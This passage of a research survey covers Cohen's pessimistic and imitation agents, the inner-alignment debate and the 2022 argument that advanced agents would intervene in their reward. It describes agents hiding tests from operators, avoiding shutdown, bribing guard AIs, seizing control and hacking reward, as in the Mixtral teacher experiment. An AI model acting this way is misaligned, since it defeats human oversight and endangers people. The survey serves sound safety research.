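A weaker version needs no threshold. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gives to harm, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the true theory's starting weight. With the same numbers, keeping the bound below 1% requires every product to be below 10⁻⁷. For example, a theory with a weight of one half would have to give harm a probability below two in ten million.

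These bounds need no mentor, but someone has to specify the harm, a requirement Theorem 11 was designed to avoid. The true theory must also be on the list. A safeguard that blocks actions whose bound is too high has the same drawback as the pessimistic agent, because a single mistaken theory can push the bound over the threshold and block a harmless action.

### Making pessimism computable

Cohen and Hutter also give an algorithm that comes within a chosen margin of their agent's policy by examining every possible future up to a horizon. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a margin of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and three rewards, that means more than 10²³ possible futures. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when its list of models is very simple.

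In his post, Cohen imagines replacing the search for the worst model with an adversary, a second program that would look for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. He warns that the approximations needed to make the agent practical might invalidate the safety results.

Cohen's Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), addresses how to estimate uncertainty efficiently. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. In the basic version, computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, n, while in Cohen's it grows in proportion to n log n. For 10,000 data points, ignoring constant factors, this reduces a trillion operations to about 130,000. Other fast versions already existed, but Cohen reports that his predicts significantly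 better on standard regression tests. Those tests measure prediction from recorded data, which doesn't involve planning ahead or deciding when to ask a mentor.

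## Imitating a human demonstrator with a bound on unlikely events

The pessimistic agent still maximizes a reward, and its guarantee does not ensure that an event stays rare if the mentor would cause it only occasionally. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021; journal version 2022) dropped the reward. Their imitator tries only to act as a human demonstrator would, and it hands the choice to the demonstrator when it is unsure. They proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

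### Why a world without resets is hard

An imitation learner usually studies recorded demonstrations before it acts. Its first mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound on a learner's errors in 2010, but the bound grows with the square of the episode's length, so it guarantees nothing for an agent that acts in a single endless episode.

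According to Cohen and colleagues, all earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the world restarts, so mistakes have no lasting effects. But a sales representative who offends a client, for example, can't restart the relationship, and no simulation could anticipate what every client will want. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the imitator keep learning from the demonstrator while it acts.

### How the imitator chooses

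The imitator gives each candidate model of the demonstrator's policy a weight, which it updates only when the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small positive number.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
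3. It picks an action with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities sum to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose model A has weight 0.7 and assigns probability 0.8 to the demonstrator going left and 0.2 to going right, while model B has weight 0.3 and assigns 0.5 to each. With α = 0.1, the imitator keeps both models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that either model assigns to it, which is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

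If B is correct, the total chance of going left is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is 1.3 times the demonstrator's 0.5. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ and the true model is among those it keeps, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability 0, much as the pessimistic agent probably never takes such an action.

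The protection fails if the imitator drops the true model. In the example, if the imitator asks three times and the demonstrator goes left each time, B's weight falls below 0.1 and the imitator drops B. With only A left, there is no disagreement, so the imitator never asks again. If B is correct, the chance that the first three answers cause this mistake is one in eight. A smaller α makes the mistake less likely.

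### The bounds

Let w be the starting weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. By Theorem 2, the imitator always keeps the true policy with probability at least 1 − α/w. Theorem 1 limits how much it asks:

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The proof first bounds the squared disagreement among the kept models on the observed actions. The imitator observes the demonstrator only with probability θ, so the bound gains another factor of θ and becomes cubic. Like BoMAI's bound on exploration, this bound allows the agent to keep querying the demonstrator forever, but less and less often.

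Theorem 5, the main result, concerns any event B that the actions and observations of the first t steps determine. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator acted the whole time, and let E be the condition that the imitator always keeps the true policy. Then

P(B and E, with the imitator acting) ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

To bound the chance of B itself, one must add the α/w chance that E fails. The theorem also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator react to who chose an action.

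The proof multiplies the factors of 1 + θ over the t steps. This product would be easy to bound if θ always shrank at the expected rate, but a rare event might occur in just those histories where the imitator queries the demonstrator unusually often. The bound on B therefore falls only with a power of the logarithm of p.

The bound is very weak for ordinary parameter values. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the chance of dropping the true policy is at most 1%, but s is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Over 1,000 steps, the bound drops below 1 only if p is less than about 10 to the power −7.3 million. The theorem is most useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because the bound falls to 0 as p does.

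Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing. Since α must be well below w, halving w multiplies the bound on the number of questions by about 16. As with the pessimistic agent, an initial period with the demonstrator in charge could help, provided many rival models made different predictions.

In the paper's toy example, the imitator did far better than the bounds guarantee. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, choosing four yes-or-no features each time. Each client expects a particular mix of recommendations and quits if the evidence for a different mix becomes 100 times stronger than the evidence for the expected one. The imitator had about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. Here s is about 2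 × 10⁵⁰. The example satisfies the theorem's assumptions by construction, because the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models.

### A solution to inner alignment?

Cohen announced the paper on 18 February 2021 in a forum post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment concerns trained systems that are themselves optimizers, called mesa-optimizers. The forum's entry *Inner Alignment* compares them to humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction but who use birth control. A treacherous model of the demonstrator would behave like the simulated aliens in Dai's objection to BoMAI, predicting accurately until a false prediction served its own goal. Cohen proposed keeping several models and asking for help when their predictions differ. If the true model is among them, a treacherous model's false prediction only leads to a request for help.

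Christiano objected to the number of questions the imitator might have to ask. In the case he described in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, each bad model disagrees with the others on a different decision, so the imitator has to ask every time. A million such models would require about a million questions, whereas 20 would be enough if each answer eliminated half of the remaining models. He thought the correct model's starting weight might be below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

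Cohen conceded that his own bound was even worse than this case implies, but he called the case preposterous as a description of reality. He expected ordinary observations to eliminate a large share of the models at first. The remaining difficulty would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' total weight to the correct model's. He thought this ratio would be manageable because a treacherous program has to compute both the truth and when to deceive. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, since a short program may generate a long one and run it. If the models were a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the correct one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio around 2¹⁰⁰.

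Kosoy sketched a rule for a simpler case with two actions and deterministic models. If the treacherous models have total weight ε and the correct model has weight at least δ, her rule needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for such predictors, but thought it left open whether ε/δ is small. He also worried that running many models would take too much compute when competing systems run one, and that many safe systems might stop to ask questions at once.

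Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the imitator a perfect Bayesian. Shah answered that Bayesian updating corresponds to the training process, which could still select a treacherous model. Hubinger accepted this and withdrew the comment. He still objected that developers train neural networks by local search, which finds one good model instead of tracking all the plausible ones. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from random starting points, but Hubinger expected their errors to be highly correlated. When another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, raised the same worry, Cohen agreed and said he claimed to solve the problem only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)".

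Koen Holtman's counterexample shows how much depends on α. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally likely models and α is 10⁻⁴. The imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, so it has probably left out the true one. If all the other models turn treacherous at the same step, the ones it kept agree with each other, and the imitator acts without asking the demonstrator. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because α/w is a million. An α below 10⁻¹⁰ would keep every model in Holtman's example, but a designer who doesn't know w can't tell what value is low enough.

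Like BoMAI's performance theorems, the result requires the demonstrator's exact policy to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many contexts. Because of that assumption and because w is unknown, the post's title overstates the result, though the paper does show how disagreement can expose a treacherous model before it acts.

In a separate, undated paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine hijacking the imitator for its own ends.

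### When an optimizer stays close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while penalizing it for straying too far from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed why this penalty may fail to restrain a capable optimizer. Hutter and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were co-authors.

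The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, or base policy, to the new policy. If the new policy always does something the base policy would do one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the base policy were the trusted human's actual policy, a tight limit on the divergence would make the new policy very unlikely to do anything the human almost never does. But the base policy only predicts the human, and a careful predictor does not rule out behavior merely because it is absent from the data. If a human would never press a button but the predictor gives pressing a chance of 0.1%, a new policy that presses it 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor, even though its divergence from the human is infinite.

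Theorem 1 of the paper applies to a Bayesian imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior. For each model ν of the human, the proof constructs a second model, ν′. It copies ν until some unprecedented event E occurs and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible utility. As in the pessimistic agent's proof, no amount of data can change the two models' relative weights before E. The description of ν′ is longer by at most

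Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

Here U is the utility function, v is the target value, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is the length of a short search program. At least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief therefore supports the near-optimal policy, and an optimizer can switch to that policy using about Δ bits.

Δ doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards. If Δ were 1,000 bits, it would average a thousandth of a bit per action over a million actions. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, and the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity (Proposition 2). Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The result is dangerous if nearly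 maximal reward requires harmful behavior and the agent can find that behavior.

They looked for a mild version of this effect in the language model Mixtral-8x7B. A copy trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher, and the original model played a student. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive each student reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of text), with a limit of 10 or 20 nats on total divergence.

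The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for more replies. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. It used most of its limit in the first few exchanges, after which the original model itself predicted continued silence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty replies were at least as frequent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, chose the original teacher over the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat version in 85%.

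A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep answering a student with silence, but this is a judgment because they could not measure what the writers of the training text would do. They also acknowledge that Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an optimizer can exploit simple behavior that its base policy does not rule out, but it does not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general.

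The remedy is to use the 2021 imitator as the base policy. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the human (Theorem 4). Suppose the human would behave in some harmful way with probability 10⁻¹². Always behaving that way would require a divergence of at least 27.6 nats, so a limit of 20 nats rules it out, whatever the treacherous models predict.

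If the kept models disagree too much, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, and the agent must then ask for help or do nothing. The imitator cannot be run as defined, so the remedy remains untested. Cohen and colleagues mention approximating it with an ensemble of models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

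Work in 2025 and 2026 continued to study both pessimism and divergence penalties. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the learned reward instead of the base policy. With an ordinary reward model, removing the divergence penalty led to reward hacking. With the pessimistic reward model, policies did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the base policy. This is evidence against treating distance from the base policy as a measure of harm, but it doesn't provide a bound on unprecedented events.

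*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) develops theory for imitation learners that are penalized for diverging from a reference policy, which may itself have been trained by imitation. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses such a penalty in planning, with a reference policy estimated from data, and compares it with rules that score each action by a lower bound on its utility. Both allow a learned reference policy, which the 2024 paper identified as the source of danger with more capable optimizers.

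## The 2022 argument that advanced agents would intervene in their reward

Cohen and his co-authors designed BoMAI and the pessimistic agent partly because a capable reward maximizer might take control of its own reward, a danger they had described only briefly. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) made the case for expecting this. It argued that an advanced agent that had to learn its goal from data while planning in an unknown environment would intervene in whatever procedure people had set up to inform it about that goal.

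The article appeared in *AI Magazine*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) publishes, and it has two different abstracts. In the abstract of the version published on 29 August 2022, Cohen and colleagues "argue" for their conclusion "given a few assumptions". In the abstract on the AAAI's site, they consider a "formal idealized agent" and "find" that it can never separate a message from what the message refers to. The published abstract describes the article more accurately, because the article relies on informal argument rather than theorems.

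### A box that shows how good the world is

The central example sets aside the problem of deciding what is good by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number correctly reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. People point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. An agent that learned to raise the number on the box would make the world better.

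It would be simpler to tell the agent in words to improve the world. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly, though he did not call it impossible. Without one, information about the goal has to reach the agent through physical equipment. Designers also can't give the agent a complete model of the real world, as they can give a chess program the rules of chess. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and at least two world-models fit its experience:

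- In the box model, reward equals the number that the box displays.
- In the camera model, reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models (μ_dist and μ_prox), because the box is farther from the agent's computer than the camera is. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so past rewards fit both models equally well. As with BoMAI's typed and stored numbers, the agent can't learn which model is right from more rewards of the same kind.

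Suppose a sheet of paper marked 0.9 blocks the camera's view of the box, which shows 0.4. The box model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because the equipment passes on the number in front of the camera. The test refutes the box model, and no test of this kind could refute the camera model while the equipment works.

Designers might stage such cases and press a button to mark the rewards as errors. Cohen replied in the interview that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough steps like this might make the camera model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight. He wanted other researchers to study whether that could work.

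The ambiguity also arises without rewards. In an assistance game, an agent tries to help a person while inferring the person's goal, for example from recordings of the person's actions. The agent might conclude that the person acts to bring about good results, or that the goal is to have human-like actions entered into its machine. In the second case, it might take over the machine to keep entering such actions. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an analogous failure of approximate solutions to assistance games. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss the second conclusion from the start here than when it learns from rewards.

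### Six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. An advanced agent is not likely to have a large built-in bias against the camera model in favor of the box model.
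4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent will test where its reward comes from. Assumptions 5 and 6 imply that, given the result of that test, people will lose a struggle with it for control.

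### Asking where reward comes from

Cohen and colleagues support the assumption of human-level hypothesis generation with the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at working out what causes the depression and what might relieve it.

Cohen accepts the objection that a system can be highly skilled at narrow tasks without asking such questions. A chess program, for example, needs no theory of where its reward comes from, since training can give it good habits of play directly. But he thinks that many difficult and valuable jobs require learning during the work. His example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays of each game finding out what earns reward and the rest using what it has found.

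The agent then uses rational planning to decide whether to investigate. It should investigate if the two models are comparably plausible, its future is long and testing them would sacrifice little reward, but not if it considers one model a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. The same reasoning leads AIXI to try an unfamiliar button.

An advanced agent does not have to plan like this. Cohen's pessimistic agent, for example, judges each policy by its worst plausible result, so it may refuse an experiment that looks worthwhile on average. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea asked why rational planning needed a separate assumption, Cohen answered that he had to flag it because he had deliberately designed an agent that violates it. He added that he expected ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do weigh the value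 of information.

### When a test pays

Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.6 per step under either model. Covering the camera's view once costs 2 units of reward in total, for instance in lost working time. If the camera model is true, the agent can afterwards keep a 1 in front of the camera and gain an extra 0.4 at every step. If the box model is true, the agent goes back to work. With H steps left and a belief of p in the camera model, the test is worth

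p × 0.4H − 2

If p is 0.1 and 1,000 steps remain, the test raises expected reward by 0.1 × 400 − 2 = 38 units. The table shows how strong the agent's belief must be for the test to raise expected reward at different horizons.

| Steps left | Gain if the camera model is true | Belief needed for the test to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | No belief is high enough |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.0005% |

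At p = 0.1, the agent would not cover the camera permanently without a test. If the number on the box fell to 0.2 when the agent stopped working, permanent covering would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 per step, less than half of what honest work earns. In the test, the agent sees its reward follow the paper and not the box, so its belief in the camera model rises to nearly 1. Keeping control of the camera then becomes the better plan, even though the agent's initial belief was weak and the test gave up little reward.

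### Bias towards the intended goal

An agent might never reach this point if it started out nearly certain of the box model, as it could with a prior that favors simple models. For a program that has only observed chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a very short hypothesis. The alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen agrees that the chess program would probably dismiss the longer model and that his argument does not apply to it.

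He expects a smaller difference for an agent that works in the real world. Such an agent already has to represent cameras, computers and people to do its job, so a model in which the camera determines its reward adds little. If the prior halves the weight for every extra bit, the agent would initially give a camera model 7 bits longer than the box model a probability of about 0.8%. In the example above, that is enough to make testing worthwhile with 1,000 steps left. With a million steps left, testing would be worthwhile even if the camera model were 17 bits longer than the box model.

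Developers could avoid the problem by keeping their agents in toy worlds, as they did with programs that predict protein structures. Cohen replies that people currently add value by spotting which toy problems have useful solutions, but a very advanced agent could spot them better, so developers would have little reason to confine it. He also considers it dogmatic to rule out a reasonable hypothesis without evidence, and thinks such dogmatism would make an agent less competent in general. This only partly supports his assumption, since an agent could be dogmatic about its goal and open-minded about everything else.

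### The cost of an experiment

The calculation above leaves out the people who run the agent. If they catch it covering the camera, they may switch it off, and it would lose all its future reward. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 steps left, a risk of about 6% of being switched off is enough to make the test lower the agent's expected reward. A longer horizon does not help much, because the agent also has more reward to lose.

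Cohen answers that the cost of an experiment means the cost of the least costly one available. Saying that this cost is high is therefore a claim about every plan a very capable agent could devise. He doubts that human operators could block every low-cost, inconspicuous option. He accepts that the assumption fails for agents with short horizons, and it is hard to see how a chess program could arrange a test through its moves.

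After publication, Cohen also noticed a gap in the list of assumptions. The argument works only if a test exists, and none does if the agent has stopped observing its reward. He pointed out that assumption 4 covers this case if a nonexistent test is treated as infinitely expensive, but said that two separate assumptions would have been clearer.

### Gaining control and beating opponents

Once the agent is convinced of the camera model, it needs a way to gain lasting control of the camera. Assumption 5 puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks this is impossible. Cohen argues that even an agent that only prints text on a screen can influence whoever reads it, and that this person can act in the world for the agent. He makes an exception for designs like BoMAI's sealed room, where physical arguments might rule out any influence on the outside world.

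Assumption 5 is still generous. Being unable to prove that a particular lock is impossible to pick does not mean that someone with enough skill could probably pick it. The case for it is strongest where the agent has many different routes to control and needs only one.

People would resist, and assumption 6 says that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably win. They could also enlist other AI systems to guard it. Cohen has two replies, depending on how capable the guards are:

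- If the guards are less capable than the agent, it can offer to secure maximum reward for them as well. A guard that would intervene in its own reward if it knew how has no reason to refuse.
- If two agents are equally capable, they can cooperate to secure both their rewards at little extra cost. A system that protects one of them from comets also protects the other.

An interviewer suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen thought this would be unstable. He compared it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court, with everyone else hoping the balls collide above the basket every time.

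His replies apply to guards that maximize long-term reward and believe the offer, but not to guards with a different design, such as an imitator that acts as a human guard would. Such a guard might still be too weak to stop the agent, but it would have no reason to accept the offer.

### From the camera to human survival

A sheet of paper secures the agent's reward only until someone removes the paper. To get a reward of 1 at every future step, the agent therefore has to make sure nobody can interfere. One interviewer asked whether the agent would simply overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward instead. Cohen answered that it would still have to protect the computer, because people would shut it down if they noticed the change.

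The agent also faces threats other than people. Suppose it expects maximum reward for the next million years with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, and no reward otherwise. Cohen says it would still act to raise that probability to 1 − 10⁻⁷, for instance by building defenses against comets. This would add about 0.9 expected years of maximum reward. People would ask whether such a small reduction in risk justified using the energy, but energy use matters to the agent only if it lowers the expected reward.

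Cohen and Hutter explained this step to general readers in The Conversation. They named asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as threats to the camera, and concluded that people would compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". If the agent won, no energy would be left for growing food.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when a camera detects a human smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the camera. Like a heroin addict, it becomes attached to the result, but it can still plan as well as before, so it might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

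An agent that remained convinced of the box model might also seek power, but only to improve the world, because the box shows how good the world really is.

The claim about every joule also depends on how risky the struggle is. An agent that already had a 99.9999% chance of permanent maximum reward would not start a war it had a 1% chance of losing. It would fight if people were a greater danger to its reward than the war, or if it could win at almost no risk. Cohen made a similar point about self-modification, saying that once an agent's reward is nearly secure, untried actions such as taking apart its own computer become less attractive to it.

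### What "likely" depends on

In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Neither abstract of the 2022 article mentions survival, and both go no further than the claim that the agent would intervene in its reward.

The ambiguity is close to a mathematical fact, since rewards that always arrive through the camera can't be evidence that the camera is irrelevant. The rest of the argument depends on judgments about how advanced agents would think and what they could do. Four of the six assumptions contain words such as "likely" and "probably", so the uncertainty compounds. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold would be 53%. At 80% each, it would be 26%.

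Cohen later estimated how likely the six assumptions were to fail for very advanced agents whose builders made no effort to avoid the problem. He deliberately erred on the side of optimism about human survival. He gave a 40% chance that at least 40% of these agents would violate the assumption about rational planning, but only a 10% chance that every one of them would violate at least one of the six assumptions.

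The word "likely" also applies only to agents that plan over a long period, keep learning about their goal from observations as they act, and work in an environment that their designers could not fully describe to them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) later proposed reporting rules and production controls for long-term planning agents.

The argument is also limited to "sufficiently advanced" agents. Cohen uses the term for systems that could take over the world if they wanted to, which makes assumption 6 true almost by definition. He makes no such claim about agents with only human ability. In the interview, he doubted that the argument would work for weaker agents at all, because an agent that could not take over would be shut down as soon as it did anything that looked bad. It would therefore get more reward by behaving well. This makes an agent's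 good behavior while it is weak poor evidence of what it would do later. Cohen thought it possible, though not especially likely, that sufficiently advanced agents were another 80 years away.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

All of this assumes an agent that tries to maximize reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not optimize reward. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network to make actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. The reward changes the network, but the network does not have to represent reward or have it as a goal.

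Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot's network led it to recognize the trash, pick it up and throw it away. If the robot later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened trash-clearing and not button-pressing. A robot that cares about clearing trash also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

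An interviewer on Hear This Idea explained the idea with dogs. Training a dog with treats may produce a dog that wants treats, whereas breeding from the best of ten puppies may produce dogs that do the task well without learning that anyone is selecting them.

Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite view:

- Developers keep the agents that earn the most reward, which might seem to favor agents that want reward. But this selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when it clears trash, a robot that wants clean floors does as well as one that wants reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their goal.
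- Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest reward. They require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, so an agent that has never tampered with its reward need not learn to do so.

He accepts that AIXI would maximize reward, because it is defined to do so, but he objects to treating it as a guide to what real training produces.

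In his main reply, Cohen returns to the video games. An agent that meets a new game has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and then do whatever raises it. Cohen uses "reward" simply as a name for such an observation. The agent may have a deeper motive for wanting a high score, but its behavior will be the same. He finds it implausible that a system could become far better than any human at collecting reward in general without trying to collect it.

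In Cohen's terms, Turner's claim that a program wants to win at chess and does not care about reward means that the program is certain reward comes from winning. Likewise, the robot that wants clean floors is certain of something like the box model. On this reading, Turner has described agents that violate assumption 3, and he and Cohen disagree about how often training produces such a strong bias.

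Cohen replies that evolution is a slow optimizer that can test a trait only by letting real people live with it. Sperm banks have not existed long enough to change human desires. A training algorithm with a good world-model could simulate a world with sperm banks, identify the policies that do badly there, and correct them in advance. He therefore expects better algorithms to leave fewer gaps between what an agent pursues and what earns reward.

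The video-game argument establishes less than Cohen claims. It shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue an unfamiliar score, but not that it would rather fake the score than play the game. If tampering was never possible during training, an agent that cares about winning and one that cares about the displayed number would have earned the same reward, and training could have produced either. A commenter on Cohen's work compared the agent that cares about winning to a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but declines it because it would change what he values. The monk forms the hypothesis but does not act on it. Cohen replied that he meant assumption 1 to cover an agent that deliberately models the origin of its reward, and he regretted that the wording did not make this clear.

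Turner is therefore right that training a system with reinforcement learning does not necessarily make it seek reward. Cohen's argument is sound for agents that plan explicitly to maximize a reward they are still learning about, which includes AIXI and its close approximations. People disagree about how many practical algorithms belong in that group. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute, and cites the writer gwern, who told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

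An agent could also take control of its reward without valuing it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the 2022 argument, remarked that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent anyone from changing its values in ways it did not endorse. The AI would then be seeking power to serve some other goal, which is Omohundro's old concern. This would not require the camera model.

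By 2025, Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. His earlier argument assumed that a system starts training with no information about reward, so early training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, including descriptions of AI systems that seek it. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

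## Proposed ways to avoid reward intervention, and evidence from trained systems

In their 2022 article, Cohen and colleagues review five ways to keep an advanced agent from intervening in its reward and give their biggest concerns about them. The five are myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. Each is meant to produce an agent for which at least one of the six assumptions fails. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen called the search for such agents the most promising source of new ideas in AI safety.

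### Short horizons

Myopia is meant to undermine the assumption that an agent loses little by testing where its reward comes from, since a test takes up much of a short horizon. A myopic agent plans only a short way ahead, but it can still learn from its whole past. BoMAI combines myopia with a sealed room, which is meant to undermine the assumption that the agent has some way to gain control.

Cohen is concerned with how long a horizon designers can safely allow. He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to raise its reward over the next hour. But if a clock marks the end of that hour, the agent could gain more reward by breaking the clock. Designers would then have to consider how long breaking the clock takes, which is probably much less time than seizing power.

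A short horizon also does not correct an agent's misunderstanding of its task. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that is supposed to imitate people one step at a time. The agent sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and starts turning the universe into them. In experiments on trained systems by Farquhar and colleagues, the MONA method prevented some multi-step hacks, but it does not prevent single-step ones.

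### Imitation

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. It doesn't weigh the costs and benefits of finding out where reward comes from, so the assumption about rational planning doesn't apply to it. No human has ever taken over the world, so an imitation learner that did so would be making an obvious prediction error. Cohen said his ideal outcome would be for everyone to use imitation learning and ignore his other proposals.

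Cohen acknowledged that others in AI safety disagree. Christiano's worry about treacherous models of the demonstrator, for example, applies to any imitator that must choose among many models. Imitation also offers no obvious way to outperform the person being imitated, and Cohen expected some developers to reject that limit.

### Quantilization

Quantilization is a compromise between imitation and maximization. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarized her results. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each possible action, and a fraction q. It then works as follows:

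1. It ranks the actions by expected reward.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it behaves more like an optimizer that can choose any action the person might take.

Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding them up gives

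expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

for any cost that is never negative. Nobody has to define the cost in advance, so the bound covers harms that the designers did not think of.

Suppose a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a plan that causes $1 million of damage, and every other plan is harmless. The person's expected damage is $100. If the harmful plan has the highest expected reward, a maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability 1 in 100, so its expected damage is $10,000, or 100 times the person's. Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit expected damage in this way.

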